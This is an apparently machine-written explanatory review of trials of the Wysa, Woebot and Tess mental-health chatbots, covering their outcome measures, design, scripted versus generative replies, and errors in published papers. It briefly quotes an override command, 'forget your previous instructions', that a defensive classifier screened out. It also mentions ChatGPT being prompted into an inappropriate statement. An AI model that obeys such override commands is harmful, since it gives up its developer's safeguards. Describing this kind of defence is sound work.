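# Do chatbots such as Wysa and Woebot improve mood? The trials and their limits

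## What are Wysa and Woebot, and how do studies measure a change in mood?

Woebot and Wysa are chatbots, or conversational agents, that exchange written messages with users to relieve low mood and anxiety. Both reached the public in 2017, and both draw mainly on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. An early predecessor was ELIZA, a program described by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in 1966, which mostly turned the user's statements back into questions. Campbell, in *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, counts ELIZA as the first therapy chatbot.

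Alison Darcy, a clinical psychologist who had done research at Stanford University, developed Woebot with the company she founded, Woebot Labs (later Woebot Health). Mack reports in *Woebot Labs debuts fully AI mental health chatbot via Facebook Messenger* that it started on Facebook Messenger and cost $39 a month after two free weeks. Touchkin, a company that works across India, North America and the United Kingdom, developed Wysa.

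### What a session looks like

The first trial of Woebot, reported in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), tested it on students. A conversation opened with questions about what was going on in the user's life and how the user felt, which could be answered with a word or an emoji. A short lesson followed, either a video or a word game about cognitive distortions, which are habitual errors of thinking such as taking one mistake as proof of general failure. The exchange took between 90 seconds and ten minutes. Every day or two, the program sent a message to start another. It also followed up on a goal the user had set, and once a week it sent a chart of the user's moods with a line or two of comment.

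The routine was much the same seven years later in Woebot Health's *Woebot, your behavioral health copilot* (2024), a booklet for health insurers in which the reader plays "Andre", an invented user under stress at work. Andre says he is nervous about a meeting on Thursday and agrees to work on the problem. He types in the thoughts behind the feeling: he is going to get fired, and he is a total failure and everyone knows it. Then he labels the distortion in each thought and rewrites it. The exercise is ordinary CBT and long predates chatbots. Fitzpatrick and her co-authors adapted their material from self-help books, including David Burns's *Feeling Good*.

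Wysa users type freely, and the app chooses a path through the conversation based on the message. The path leads to an exercise, such as reframing a thought, planning an enjoyable activity or practising mindfulness, and often ends with a question about whether the exercise helped. *An Empathy-Driven, Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agent (Wysa) for Digital Mental Well-Being* (Inkster, Sarda and Subramanian, 2018) studied an early version that offered only the free chatbot, without the human coaching that Wysa sold as a paid extra. People wrote the core content of both Wysa and Woebot in advance, and neither company offers its chatbot as a crisis service.

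### Where the two programs stand in late 2026

In April 2025, Woebot Health told users by email that it would retire the Woebot app on June 30, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Aguilar (2025) confirmed the closure that week in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*; Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting US Food and Drug Administration requirements. Eight months earlier, Woebot Health had put its users at 1.5 million. Because nobody can now download Woebot, its trials are of interest for what they imply about similar programs.

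Wysa is still in business and in 2026 lists four products: Gateway, Navigator, Copilot and AI Self-Help. Navigator gathers an organisation's support services in one place. Copilot links the app to human coaches and therapists, for whom it also screens users' mood. The company has also absorbed Kins, a physical therapy provider, and works with April Health on mental health care in primary care practices. It claims more than 6 million users.

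Wysa's best-known public role is in NHS Talking Therapies, the health service's programme of psychological treatment for anxiety and depression. Services there use Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant to collect information from people who refer themselves for treatment. They also offer Wysa's self-help app to patients on the waiting list, as Health Tech World's *AI therapy works best when patients feel emotionally connected to chatbot* (2025) reported last December.

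Official backing covers only the referral tool. In *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, ruled that services may use the assistant for three years while the NHS collects more evidence. In NICE's *Recommendations*, the committee notes that it does not expect such tools to affect patients' outcomes directly, so the ruling does not establish whether talking to Wysa improves mood.

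Wysa's *Digital support across the whole NHS TT pathway* reports more than 185,000 clients supported in Talking Therapies. Health Tech Digital reports over 178,000 users of the referral assistant alone, which suggests that most of those clients used Wysa as a referral form.

### What the questionnaires ask

Studies of these programs rely on a few short questionnaires that participants fill in themselves. Three of them appear in the first Woebot trial.

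| Scale | What it asks about | Period | Score | Usual cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) | Nine symptoms of depression | Past two weeks | 0 to 27, higher is worse | Mild from 5, moderate from 10, moderately severe from 15, severe from about 20 |
| GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale) | Seven symptoms of anxiety | Past two weeks | 0 to 21, higher is worse | Moderate from about 10, severe from about 15 |
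| PANAS (Positive and Negative Affect Schedule) | Twenty feelings, half pleasant and half unpleasant | Current feelings | Two separate scores, each 10 to 50 | None |

The PHQ-9 follows the psychiatric manual's criteria for major depression. Its items cover loss of interest, feeling down, sleep, energy, appetite, feeling bad about oneself, concentration, restless or slowed movement, and thoughts of suicide. Respondents rate how often they experience each one, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The first two items are also used alone as a quick screen called the PHQ-2.

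Only one of the nine items is directly about feeling low, so a person's score can fall several points because they sleep and eat better, even if they feel about as sad as before. Something like this may have happened among the Woebot users Fitzpatrick and colleagues followed. Their scores changed most on the items about movement and appetite, and hardly changed on the item about feeling down.

Because the PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, the final questionnaire in a two-week trial covers the whole period of use, including the first day. It can miss an improvement that came late, and it cannot show whether someone felt better in the minutes after an exercise. Inkster and colleagues, who used PHQ-9 scores from inside the Wysa app, point out that such data are neither momentary nor real-time.

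The GAD-7 works the same way, with questions about symptoms such as nervousness, uncontrollable worry and trouble relaxing. The PANAS comes closest to what most people mean by mood. Respondents rate words such as "excited", "determined", "scared" and "ashamed" from 1 to 5. The pleasant and unpleasant words have separate totals because a person can become less scared without becoming more excited.

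### Feeling better, scoring lower and recovering

Claims about these chatbots often fail to distinguish between a better mood, a lower symptom score and recovery from an illness. Wysa, for example, reports that 98% of its Talking Therapies clients say its tools help them feel better. These clients were answering a feedback question, and someone could truthfully give that answer and be just as depressed a week later. A lower PHQ-9 score is stronger evidence because it means the person reports fewer or less frequent symptoms over two weeks.

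Showing recovery requires even more evidence, because a clinician has to diagnose the disorder, normally by interview, and later find that the person no longer meets the criteria. Neither of the early studies could have shown recovery, because Fitzpatrick and her co-authors recruited students who identified themselves as having symptoms, and the Wysa users in the 2018 study were anonymous, with no known clinical history.

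A symptom score can also change when mood does not. At the end of the Woebot trial, the chatbot group had lower PHQ-9 scores than the comparison group, but Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no significant difference on either half of the PANAS, the only scale in the trial that measured current feelings. On a strict reading, the trial is evidence about depressive symptoms and does not support a claim about mood. When Wysa advertises research "showing improvements in mood and wellbeing outcomes", it makes sense to check which scale the researchers used.

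### What a trial compares

Symptoms change whether or not anyone uses a chatbot. People tend to look for help when they feel at their worst, and a group selected for extreme scores will usually score closer to average the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2026) reports an NHS trial of Wysa in which the average PHQ-9 score fell by 2.6 points over twelve weeks, both among patients with the app and among those without it. Without the comparison group, readers might have credited Wysa with the improvement.

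A trial therefore needs a comparator, which is what the people without the chatbot receive, and chance should decide who gets which. In the Woebot trial, a computer drew a number between 0 and 1 for each of 70 students. Those with a number below 0.5 got a link to Woebot, and the others got a link to an e-book on depression in college students. This randomisation prevents keener or healthier students from choosing the chatbot for themselves. The groups may still differ by chance, and with 70 people the differences can be fairly large, but they tend to shrink as a trial grows.

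The meaning of a good result depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Minimal controls, such as a waiting list, questionnaires alone, a leaflet or an e-book, have little or no active content. Active controls, such as another program, a self-help course or therapy with a human, take similar time and create similar expectations of improvement. If a chatbot beats an e-book, the reason could be the CBT exercises, the daily reminders or the expectation that a new program will help. Fitzpatrick and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their e-book contained no CBT-specific material, so they could not separate the effect of the conversation from that of the CBT inside it. They recommended an interactive online CBT course as a future comparator.

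Some participants also drop out before the final measurement, which researchers call attrition. It distorts a comparison most when one group loses many more people than the other. In the Woebot trial, 31% of the e-book group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. An analysis of only those who stayed would have compared nearly all of the Woebot group with the more patient two-thirds of the e-book group.

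Intention-to-treat analysis, the standard defence, keeps everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they used the program or stayed in the study. Fitzpatrick and her co-authors estimated the missing scores from the data they had, assuming that those data captured any relevant differences between the dropouts and the others. A trial's own data cannot confirm that assumption. In the NHS trial, Meinert and colleagues lost 30 of 76 patients. Their statistician advised against estimating so many missing scores in so small a sample, so their results describe only the 46 who remained.

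### How big is the difference?

Because studies use different scales, researchers convert their results into a common unit called the effect size, written *d* or *g*. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the group's average.

In the Woebot trial, for example, the e-book group averaged 13.67 on the PHQ-9 at the end and the Woebot group averaged 11.14, a gap of about 2.5 points. The standard deviations at the start were 5.2 and 6.7, or about 6 overall.

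*d* = 2.5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.42

The published figure is 0.44. By the usual convention, which Campbell repeats, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.42 means that when one person is drawn at random from each group, the chatbot user will have the better score about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

Some studies report that probability itself as their effect size, and readers can mistake it for *d*. Inkster and colleagues, for example, report 0.63 for Wysa, which by their own conversion corresponds to a *d* of about 0.47. The value of *d* also depends on the spread of scores in the sample. The same 2.5 points would give a *d* of 0.63 if the standard deviation were 4, so a trial that admits only people with similar scores can report a larger effect for the same amount of relief.

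An average difference of 2.5 points on the PHQ-9 does not show how many patients improved noticeably. Clinicians often treat a fall of 5 points, about the width of one severity band, as the smallest real improvement. But this rule of thumb is for judging one person's score before and after treatment, not a gap between two group averages. A gap of 2.5 might mean that every chatbot user improved by an extra 2.5 points, which few of them would notice, or that half improved by an extra 5 and the rest by nothing extra. Counting how many people in each group improved by 5 points or more would help distinguish these cases.

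Researchers use a lower threshold for differences between groups. Meinert and colleagues designed their trial to detect a 2-point difference, which they considered clinically meaningful, and calculated that they would need 393 patients for an 80% chance of detecting it. A 5-point difference between groups would be very hard to achieve. With a standard deviation of 6 points, it corresponds to an effect size of 0.83, while Campbell puts the effect size of antidepressant drugs at about 0.31, or a little under 2 points with the same standard deviation.

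## How much of what these agents do is scripted, and how much is learned?

At the time of their founding studies, in 2017, Woebot and Wysa used replies that people had written in advance. The learned parts were classifiers, models trained on labelled examples to sort users' messages into categories. A message's category helped determine which prepared reply came next. Large language models, which can compose new sentences, came later, and the two companies used them differently.

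### One message through a scripted agent

A scripted agent follows a decision tree. Each point in the tree, or node, holds a prewritten message and rules for choosing the next node. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* describes Woebot as such a tree. Users could choose a suggested answer or type their own, and Woebot used language processing at specific points.

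Suppose a student in that trial starts the day's conversation and is asked "How are you feeling?" If she taps an answer for loneliness, the program doesn't have to interpret it, because the button leads to a fixed, sympathetic message that includes the line "I guess we all feel a little lonely sometimes". Anyone else who taps that button at that point gets the same message.

Suppose she then reaches a point where the program uses language processing, and types that she has quarrelled with her flatmate and can't stop thinking about it. A classifier puts the message into one of its categories, perhaps "relationship problems", and the program moves to the node for that category. The reply there has to suit a divorce as well as a quarrel with a flatmate. Later versions of Woebot asked the user to confirm the category. In an example from Woebot Health, the program suggests that the user is feeling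 low and has relationship problems, then asks whether that is right.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues kept the structure of Woebot's decision tree the same for every participant, and nothing people typed changed its parameters. They describe the content as tailored, meaning that different answers led to different nodes. Someone who reported feeling anxious, for example, was offered help with whatever was causing it. The weekly mood chart was more individual, because software looked for patterns in each person's entries and could report that Tuesday had been their best day. On the first day, Woebot told users that it was like a "choose your own adventure self-help book" and that it might not fully understand what they needed.

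A program can run a CBT exercise with very little understanding. When users rewrite their own negative thoughts, they do all the interpreting, and the software only has to show the next instruction. Woebot Health likewise argues that success "does not depend on perfect understanding" because the exercise deals with the user's thoughts and not Woebot's. The argument is weaker for the steps before the exercise, where the program can miscategorize a user's problem and choose an unrelated exercise.

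Wysa has a similar design, but users type more. *Examining a brief web and longitudinal app-based intervention [Wysa]*, a 2024 paper about the app's use in Singapore, describes a "rules-based approach" in which algorithms classify what users type, a decision tree guides the conversation, and clinicians write and validate fixed replies. A 2025 review, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, instead calls Wysa a hybrid because it detects the user's feelings and intentions and selects from a large database of responses. The two accounts are compatible because people wrote all of the responses in that database. Having many responses to select from makes a conversation feel less like filling in a form.

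### How good was the sorting?

Inkster and colleagues' 2018 study included a test of a Wysa classifier meant to detect objections, either refusals ("I don't want to do this") or complaints ("That's not what I said"). Users object when the script has gone wrong, and a program that misses an objection is likely to continue as if the user had agreed.

The researchers labelled by hand all 8,075 messages that 129 users had sent, and found 128 objections. The classifier skipped 1,464 of the messages because they contained emoticons, special characters or several lines of text. On the other 6,611, it had an accuracy of 99.2%, a precision of 74.7% and a recall of 62.1%. Only one set of whole numbers fits those rates:

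| | Flagged as an objection | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objection | 59 | 36 | 95 |
| No objection | 20 | 6,496 | 6,516 |
| Total | 79 | 6,532 | 6,611 |

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the classifier got right:

(59 + 6,496) ÷ 6,611 = 99.2%

Precision is the share of its flags that were correct:

59 ÷ 79 = 74.7%

Recall is the share of real objections that it caught:

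59 ÷ 95 = 62.1%

The high accuracy figure is weak evidence that the classifier detects objections well, because objections are so rare. A classifier that never flagged anything would still be right about 6,516 of the 6,611 messages, or 98.6%. Wysa's classifier was about 0.6 percentage points more accurate than that.

Recall is more informative: the classifier missed more than a third of the objections it processed. Its recall across all users' objections was probably lower. If 95 of the 128 objections were in messages it processed, the other 33 were in messages it skipped, so it caught 59 of 128, or 46%.

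Inkster and colleagues concluded that the model needed more tuning to reduce both kinds of error. They tested one classifier as it stood in 2017, so their results are a poor guide to how Wysa performs today. The test also shows why a company's accuracy figure means little without the number of cases the classifier was supposed to find.

### Complaints of being misunderstood

Only 1.6% of the messages in that study were objections, but this figure may undercount Wysa's misunderstandings, because someone who gets an odd reply may just tap the next button or close the app. Asking users directly is a better way to detect such misunderstandings, and both founding studies did so.

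Fitzpatrick and colleagues asked the Woebot group, originally 34 people, what was worst about using it. The most common complaint, from ten people, was that the bot could not understand some responses or got confused by unexpected answers. Two others found the conversations repetitive, and four reported segments that looped.

Wysa's users complained less. Of the 282 feedback responses Inkster and colleagues collected, 91 were unfavourable, and 13 of those were complaints that the app did not understand or repeated itself. But most of the responses answered a question about whether Wysa had helped the user feel better, which does not invite complaints about the conversation. Users also gave about 91% of the responses by tapping ready-made options. The options for what the app could improve included "Understand me better" and "Too repetitive", so Wysa's designers evidently expected both complaints.

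The agents misunderstand users and repeat themselves because the tree has a limited number of categories and replies. An unusual message ends up in the wrong category, and someone who comes back every day with the same problem will eventually read the same reply again. A later study of Wysa, *User perceptions and experiences of an AI-driven conversational agent*, found that people liked the chatbot's personality and lack of judgement, but that limitations in its AI were a considerable obstacle to acceptance. It recommended more personalisation and more awareness of context.

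### What changes when a model writes the reply

A generative agent composes its replies with a large language model, so it does not need a stock of them. The model is trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and it bases each reply on the conversation so far and the developer's instructions. The student who quarrelled with her flatmate would get a reply about the flatmate, and the agent could follow if she changed the subject halfway through or asked what to say to him tomorrow.

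The drawback of a generative agent is that nobody reads its replies before the user does. Clinicians can approve every sentence in a decision tree, but with a generative agent they can only approve the instructions and check samples of the output, and the next user may type something that no tester thought of. OpenMind's *When Your Psychologist Is an AI* contrasts Woebot and Wysa, whose clinicians had approved every response, with ChatGPT, which a journalist easily got to say that he did not love his wife. A generative agent can also reply differently to the same message on different days, so two people in the same arm of a trial may have rather different conversations.

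Generated replies do not necessarily end the old complaints. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a 2026 pilot of an early-stage generative agent, participants found the agent emotionally validating but still noted limits in its personalisation and conversational depth.

### What the two companies did with language models

A company can use a large language model without letting it write to users. Gallagher and Srinivasan (2023), in *AI at Woebot Health*, distinguish between using a model to interpret what a user has typed and using it to generate the response. In the first case, the model acts as a classifier. It picks a category, and the user gets a reply that a human wrote. Gallagher and Srinivasan, who both worked on Woebot Health's products, said this was the company's most frequent use of language models. The company allowed generated replies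 only in studies supervised by an ethics board. In March 2024, Woebot Health repeated that its own writers produced all the text its users saw.

Wysa went further, and its *Global Privacy Policy Change Log* dates the steps. The company added a section on generative AI to its terms in July 2023 and listed a generative service, Wysa+, a year later. In December 2025 it disclosed that a language model was classifying conversations for risk. In January 2026 it replaced the name "Wysa+" with "LLM enabled" to "remove confusion". According to the June 2026 version of Wysa's *Global Privacy Policy*, the app's conversation space now uses third-party language models by default, alongside Wysa's own AI, with safety checks on the model's inputs and outputs. Two UK apps, including the NHS referral assistant, have a separate notice.

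It is harder to tell how much of the conversation a model now writes. Wysa's *Privacy & Terms (child-friendly version)* tells young users that the AI cannot "free generate" responses as a generative chatbot does. In Wysa's *Responsible (Generative) AI for Mental Health*, chief executive Jo Aggarwal writes that generative AI "does not determine what Wysa will say", because a protocol approved by clinicians sets the purpose and order of the messages. But she also refers to answers "generated by Gen AI" within that protocol. Apparently the plan of the conversation is fixed, and a model may supply some of the wording. Aggarwal ruled out generative AI for conversations about trauma, self-harm and suicide, which followed Wysa's existing procedures.

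Aggarwal says Wysa wanted the change because people who had got used to ChatGPT were trying to direct the conversation themselves, whereas earlier users had let Wysa lead them through its techniques. The newer users asked for specific help or advice, which was difficult to provide without generative AI. Both the app and its users' habits have changed since the early studies, so results from the scripted Wysa may not carry over to the version people download in 2026.

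### Woebot against a generative Woebot

In late 2023, Woebot Health randomised 160 American adults to use either a scripted or a generative version of an experimental Woebot app for two weeks (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*). Both versions offered only a conversation about the user's mood, an exercise for challenging negative thoughts, and a gratitude journal. The scripted version selected its replies from a list, while in the generative version two OpenAI models, both long since superseded, wrote the replies.

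Even the generative version placed many fixed controls around the model. One classifier screened every typed message for an intention to harm oneself or others. If it flagged a message, the program kept that message from the model and offered the user a list of helplines. Another classifier caught gibberish, irrelevant questions and commands such as "forget your previous instructions". The remaining messages went to the model with a set of rules, including bans on diagnosis and medical advice. Before the user saw the reply, the software checked its format and searched it for banned words.

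The trial's primary outcome was user satisfaction, according to the registry entry reproduced in MedPath's *Participant Satisfaction With the BUILD Mobile Application*. Campellone and colleagues also measured users' sense of a bond with the program, how well it reflected their problems, how much they used it, and safety. Their paper gives no results for depression, anxiety or mood.

| Outcome | Generative (81 people) | Scripted (79 people) |
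|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the program at the end | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| User's problem reflected correctly | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |

The one large difference is in how well the program understood users. After a user described a problem, the program said how it understood the problem and asked whether that was right, and the researchers counted how often the user agreed. Some of the gap may be due to paraphrase, since users can easily agree with a reply that repeats their own words, while the scripted version had to fit the problem into a category. Still, the error rate fell from 31% to 2%, a big improvement on the most common complaint from 2017.

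Satisfaction and bond with the program were about the same in the generative and scripted groups, and participants could not tell which version they had. Campellone and colleagues report that 66% of the generative group guessed their version correctly, compared with 34% of the scripted group. If everyone picked one version or the other, 66% of each group thought they had the generative one.

Woebot Health suggested that people may find even an imperfect conversation empathic, and that checking a guess with the user itself shows empathy. That may be true, but two weeks with three features is a narrow basis for concluding that understanding doesn't matter. In a preview of the results, the company reported that symptoms fell in both groups with no difference between them, but the trial was small, and the company acknowledged that it could not have reliably detected a difference.

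To check safety, members of the study team read all 2,207 generated replies. They found none that broke the rules they had set, but four that they would rather not have sent. Three were in Spanish, because a user had typed something in Spanish. The fourth went to a user who had said only that they were feeling hungover. The model replied that this often comes from drinking too much, which "can mean having a good time and creating memories". A clinician would be unlikely to approve that line for a mental health app. The study's authors all worked for Woebot Health, so an outside review would have been more convincing.

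### What "AI-driven" leaves out

Researchers and companies apply the term "AI-driven" to all of these designs. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, a 2026 trial, uses it for Woebot, and the study of users' complaints about Wysa has it in the title. Wysa's *FAQs* call the company's NHS referral assistant an "AI-driven conversational agent", then say that it uses "transparent conditional logic" to shorten the list of questions, meaning if-then rules that skip certain questions depending on the patient's answers. The term is defensible for Woebot and Wysa, because a classifier is a form of AI, but a reader in 2026 will probably think of something like ChatGPT.

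Reviewers have the same difficulty when they try to sort the trials by technology. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) set out to exclude "static decision-tree chatbots without learning capacity". Yet its eleven trials include the 2017 Woebot study, which used the same decision tree for everyone, and it analyses a subgroup of rule-based chatbots. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accepted generative agents and hybrids. Its generative group includes Elomia, whose technique it lists as RoBERTa, a model that developers normally use to label text, not write it. One of its hybrids, Philobot, combines language models with structured decision trees.

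To know what a trial tested, readers need to check its methods section for who or what wrote the chatbot's replies. The trial's dates also matter, at least for Wysa, because the technology behind the app has changed under the same name.

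## What did trials of Woebot and Tess find against an e-book or no treatment?

In two small trials, one for each chatbot, students who used Woebot or a similar scripted chatbot called Tess finished with lower depression scores than students who got a link to an e-book. Woebot's makers and their academic partners later tested adapted versions against a waiting list, in people with substance problems and in new mothers, and found no clear effect on depression.

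### The 2017 student trial

For *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile advertised on social media for students who thought they had symptoms of depression and anxiety. By email, 115 respondents confirmed that they wanted to take part, but the researchers excluded 45 who appeared to be bots because their addresses and replies were so similar. Of the remaining 70 students, 34 got Woebot for two weeks and 36 got the e-book.

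The e-book, *Depression in College Students*, comes from the US National Institute of Mental Health. It explains the symptoms of depression and its treatments, and lists helplines. The students filled in questionnaires online at the start and again two to three weeks later, and received $10 each time.

| Scale | E-book, start | E-book, end | Woebot, start | Woebot, end | Significant difference at the end? |
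|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 13.25 | 13.67 | 14.30 | 11.14 | Yes (P = .017) |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 19.02 | 16.84 | 18.05 | 17.35 | No |
| Pleasant feelings (PANAS) | 26.19 | 26.02 | 25.54 | 26.88 | No |
| Unpleasant feelings (PANAS) | 28.74 | 27.53 | 24.87 | 25.98 | No |

The Woebot group's depression score fell by about three points, while the e-book group's barely changed. These changes are approximate because the end scores include estimates for students who dropped out. A P value of .017 means that if Woebot made no difference, a gap between the groups at least this large would occur in about 17 of every 1,000 such trials. The effect size was 0.44, slightly less than moderate.

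Anxiety fell in both groups and, on these figures, fell further with the e-book. Fitzpatrick and colleagues took the shared improvement as a sign that the e-book was a fairly strong comparator. It could just as well be regression to the mean, since the students volunteered because they felt bad and the trial had no untreated group.

An average anxiety score of 19 on a scale that stops at 21 is oddly high. It would be extreme even in a clinic, and these were students who had answered a flyer. Someone may have scored each answer from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, which would add seven points to every total. Nothing in the paper confirms this, and such an error would not change the gap between the groups.

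The researchers also looked at the nine PHQ-9 items separately in the Woebot group. The largest change was in restless or slowed movement, with an effect size of 2.09. Appetite came next at 0.65, followed by loss of interest at 0.44. Feeling down changed by only 0.14, and energy by 0.06.

An effect of 2.09 is very large for any treatment, let alone two weeks with a chatbot. If students' answers varied by about the same amount on every item, the movement item alone would account for nearly half of the group's improvement. It is hard to see why lessons about distorted thinking would reduce restlessness so much and sadness so little. Fitzpatrick and her co-authors report no such breakdown for the e-book group, so we can't tell which of these changes would have happened without Woebot.

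### Figures that do not agree

Several figures in the paper contradict each other, and some of these contradictions affect the main result. They look like mistakes made in a hurry (the journal received the manuscript 37 days after recruitment closed), and none is evidence of misconduct.

One problem is that Fitzpatrick and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how many students provided data at the end. They state that 58 of the 70 did, but the dropout rates they report, 31% with the e-book and 9% with Woebot, correspond to 11 and 3 people, which leaves 56. Their statistical test of the difference in dropout also fits 56. The table of participants adds up to 58, but it counts 24 e-book readers and all 34 Woebot users, as if nobody had left the Woebot group.

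The main analysis has a similar problem. It is an intention-to-treat analysis, so it should include all 70 students, but its published result, F(1, 48) = 6.03, suggests that it included fewer. F compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them. The 48 is the degrees of freedom, which is the number of people minus the number of quantities the analysis estimates. An analysis that adjusts for one starting score estimates three quantities, so 48 implies about 51 people. With 70 people, there would be 67 degrees of freedom.

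The discrepancy may be innocent, because some methods of combining estimated scores lower the degrees of freedom, but the paper does not mention one. The P value would be almost the same for 51 students as for 70, but the discrepancy matters because an analysis of 51 would have left out the dropouts.

The abstract gives a different result for the same comparison, F = 6.47 and P = .01. The difference affects the claim that the finding is "robust after Bonferroni correction". Testing several outcomes makes a chance positive result more likely, so the Bonferroni correction multiplies each P value by the number of tests. The paper's corrected value is .04, which is the abstract's .01 multiplied by four outcomes. The table's .017 becomes .068, or .051 if the two PANAS scores count as one outcome. Both are above the usual threshold of .05, so on the table's figures the trial's one positive finding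 narrowly misses significance after correction.

In the row for unpleasant feelings, the table lists F as 0.91, P as .912 and the effect size as 0.344. An F of 0.91 corresponds to a P of about .34, so the P value is probably in the effect size column by mistake. The difference is not significant with either P value.

A public registration, in which researchers state before recruiting what they will measure and which outcome matters most, could have settled some of these questions. Fitzpatrick and her co-authors considered their trial exempt from registration because the students were not patients. They treated all four scores as primary outcomes and found a difference only on depression, so it would help to know whether they had singled out that score in advance.

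Darcy, whose company made Woebot, was the paper's second author and corresponding author. The company also funded the payments to the students. Stanford collected all the questionnaire data and the company collected only the usage data, which limited the company's influence.

### What the e-book could not rule out

Even without these discrepancies, the trial could not have shown that talking to Woebot was what helped, because, as Fitzpatrick and colleagues concede, the e-book contained no CBT.

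CBT was not the only difference between the Woebot and e-book groups. Woebot users checked in about 12 times in two weeks, and all of them checked in at least eight times. The researchers could not track how much of the e-book anyone read, but comments from 13 students, about half of those who stayed in that group, suggested that they had read it at least once. When Woebot users named the best thing about the program, nine mentioned the daily check-ins and the accountability they created. A daily text message from a person, or from a much simpler program, might have had some of the same effect.

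An e-book also gives people little reason to come back, and Fitzpatrick and her co-authors suspect that this contributed to the dropout. The uneven dropout could have widened the gap in depression scores. In their discussion, they are careful about these points and call for a larger trial with a longer course and a follow-up. But in the abstract they conclude that chatbots appear to be an "effective way to deliver CBT", which is more than the comparison can support.

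### Tess

The company X2AI developed Tess. Mental health professionals wrote its replies in advance, as Woebot's writers did, but Tess drew on several kinds of therapy besides CBT. After each exercise, it asked whether the exercise had helped, then offered more of whatever the user had liked.

In *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues (2018) tested Tess on students from 15 American universities, with the same questionnaires and e-book as the Woebot trial. One group had access to Tess for two weeks, with daily messages from it, and another had access for four weeks, with less frequent messages.

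| | E-book | Tess for two weeks | Tess for four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| PHQ-9 at the start | 8.17 | 6.67 | 7.04 |
| GAD-7 at the start | 9.46 | 6.71 | 7.50 |
| Final questionnaires | After four weeks | After two weeks | After four weeks |
| Depression, compared with the e-book | | Lower (P = .03) | No significant difference |
| Anxiety, compared with the e-book | | Lower (P = .045) | Lower (P = .02) |

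Only one of 75 students dropped out, so attrition is not much of a problem in this trial. Fulmer and his co-authors report an effect size of 0.68 for depression, which is larger than Woebot's, and speculate that Tess's mixture of therapies explains the difference. They also report a significant difference on the PANAS for the two-week group, but do not specify whether it was in pleasant or unpleasant feelings.

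The depression result compares students who had Tess for two weeks, and answered the final questionnaires then, with an e-book group that answered them after four weeks. Depression and anxiety rose somewhat in the e-book group, and some of that rise may have come in the extra two weeks, for instance because exams were closer. It is fairer to compare the e-book group with the students who had Tess for four weeks, and they showed no significant benefit for depression.

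The two Tess groups exchanged almost the same number of messages with the program, an average of 283 and 286 per student, but the four-week group did so less often. It is reasonable to suspect that daily messages work better than occasional ones, but this trial cannot test that, because the groups also differed in how long they used Tess and when they completed the final questionnaire.

The anxiety results have a different weakness. Before anyone used Tess, the e-book group scored 2.75 points higher on the GAD-7 than the two-week group, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. Fulmer and colleagues do not say clearly whether their analysis adjusted for starting scores, and they mention an "inability to adjust for potential confounding variables". If the analysis did not adjust, much of the apparent effect on anxiety was a difference that existed before treatment.

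The final scores appear only in charts, so readers cannot easily redo the calculation. The paper also gives P = .3 for two tests it describes as significant. Their F values fit a P of about .03, so .3 is probably a misprint for .03.

Two of the five authors worked for X2AI, which paid the participants and gave the researchers free access to Tess. The researchers registered the trial retrospectively. The journal's editor allowed this because the study was exploratory, but warned in a notice that late registration does not prevent authors from changing their outcomes.

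Even taken at face value, the trial provides little evidence about treating depression, because the students' average PHQ-9 scores of 7 to 8 were in the mild range, roughly half those in the Woebot trial.

### The 2026 correction

In August 2026 the journal published a *Correction* (2026) by Fulmer and colleagues, after a request from Matthew Swift and the journal's editors. It deletes a sentence that quoted two of Tess's replies. One was a sympathetic message to lonely users that Fitzpatrick and her co-authors had quoted as Woebot's a year before the Tess paper appeared.

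The authors call the sentence an oversight. They could not replace it with a real example because X2AI has gone out of business and the transcripts no longer exist. The company kept clinical data for seven years, and the correction came after that period, so nobody can now check what Tess wrote to the students.

The correction also rewords the descriptions of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, which had been too close to those in the Woebot paper. The new wording removes the mistaken statement that a GAD-7 score below 10 indicates moderate anxiety. All the results, including the two values of P = .3, are unchanged.

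In a new paragraph on the design, Fulmer and his co-authors state that they modelled their methods on the Woebot trial in order to compare the two chatbots. Copying a design is a legitimate way to see whether a result holds up, but the copy has the same weaknesses as the original. Both trials were short, relied on student volunteers, and used an e-book that people had little reason to reread. If a chatbot can beat an e-book for reasons unrelated to therapy, both trials would show a benefit.

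### Woebot for people with substance problems

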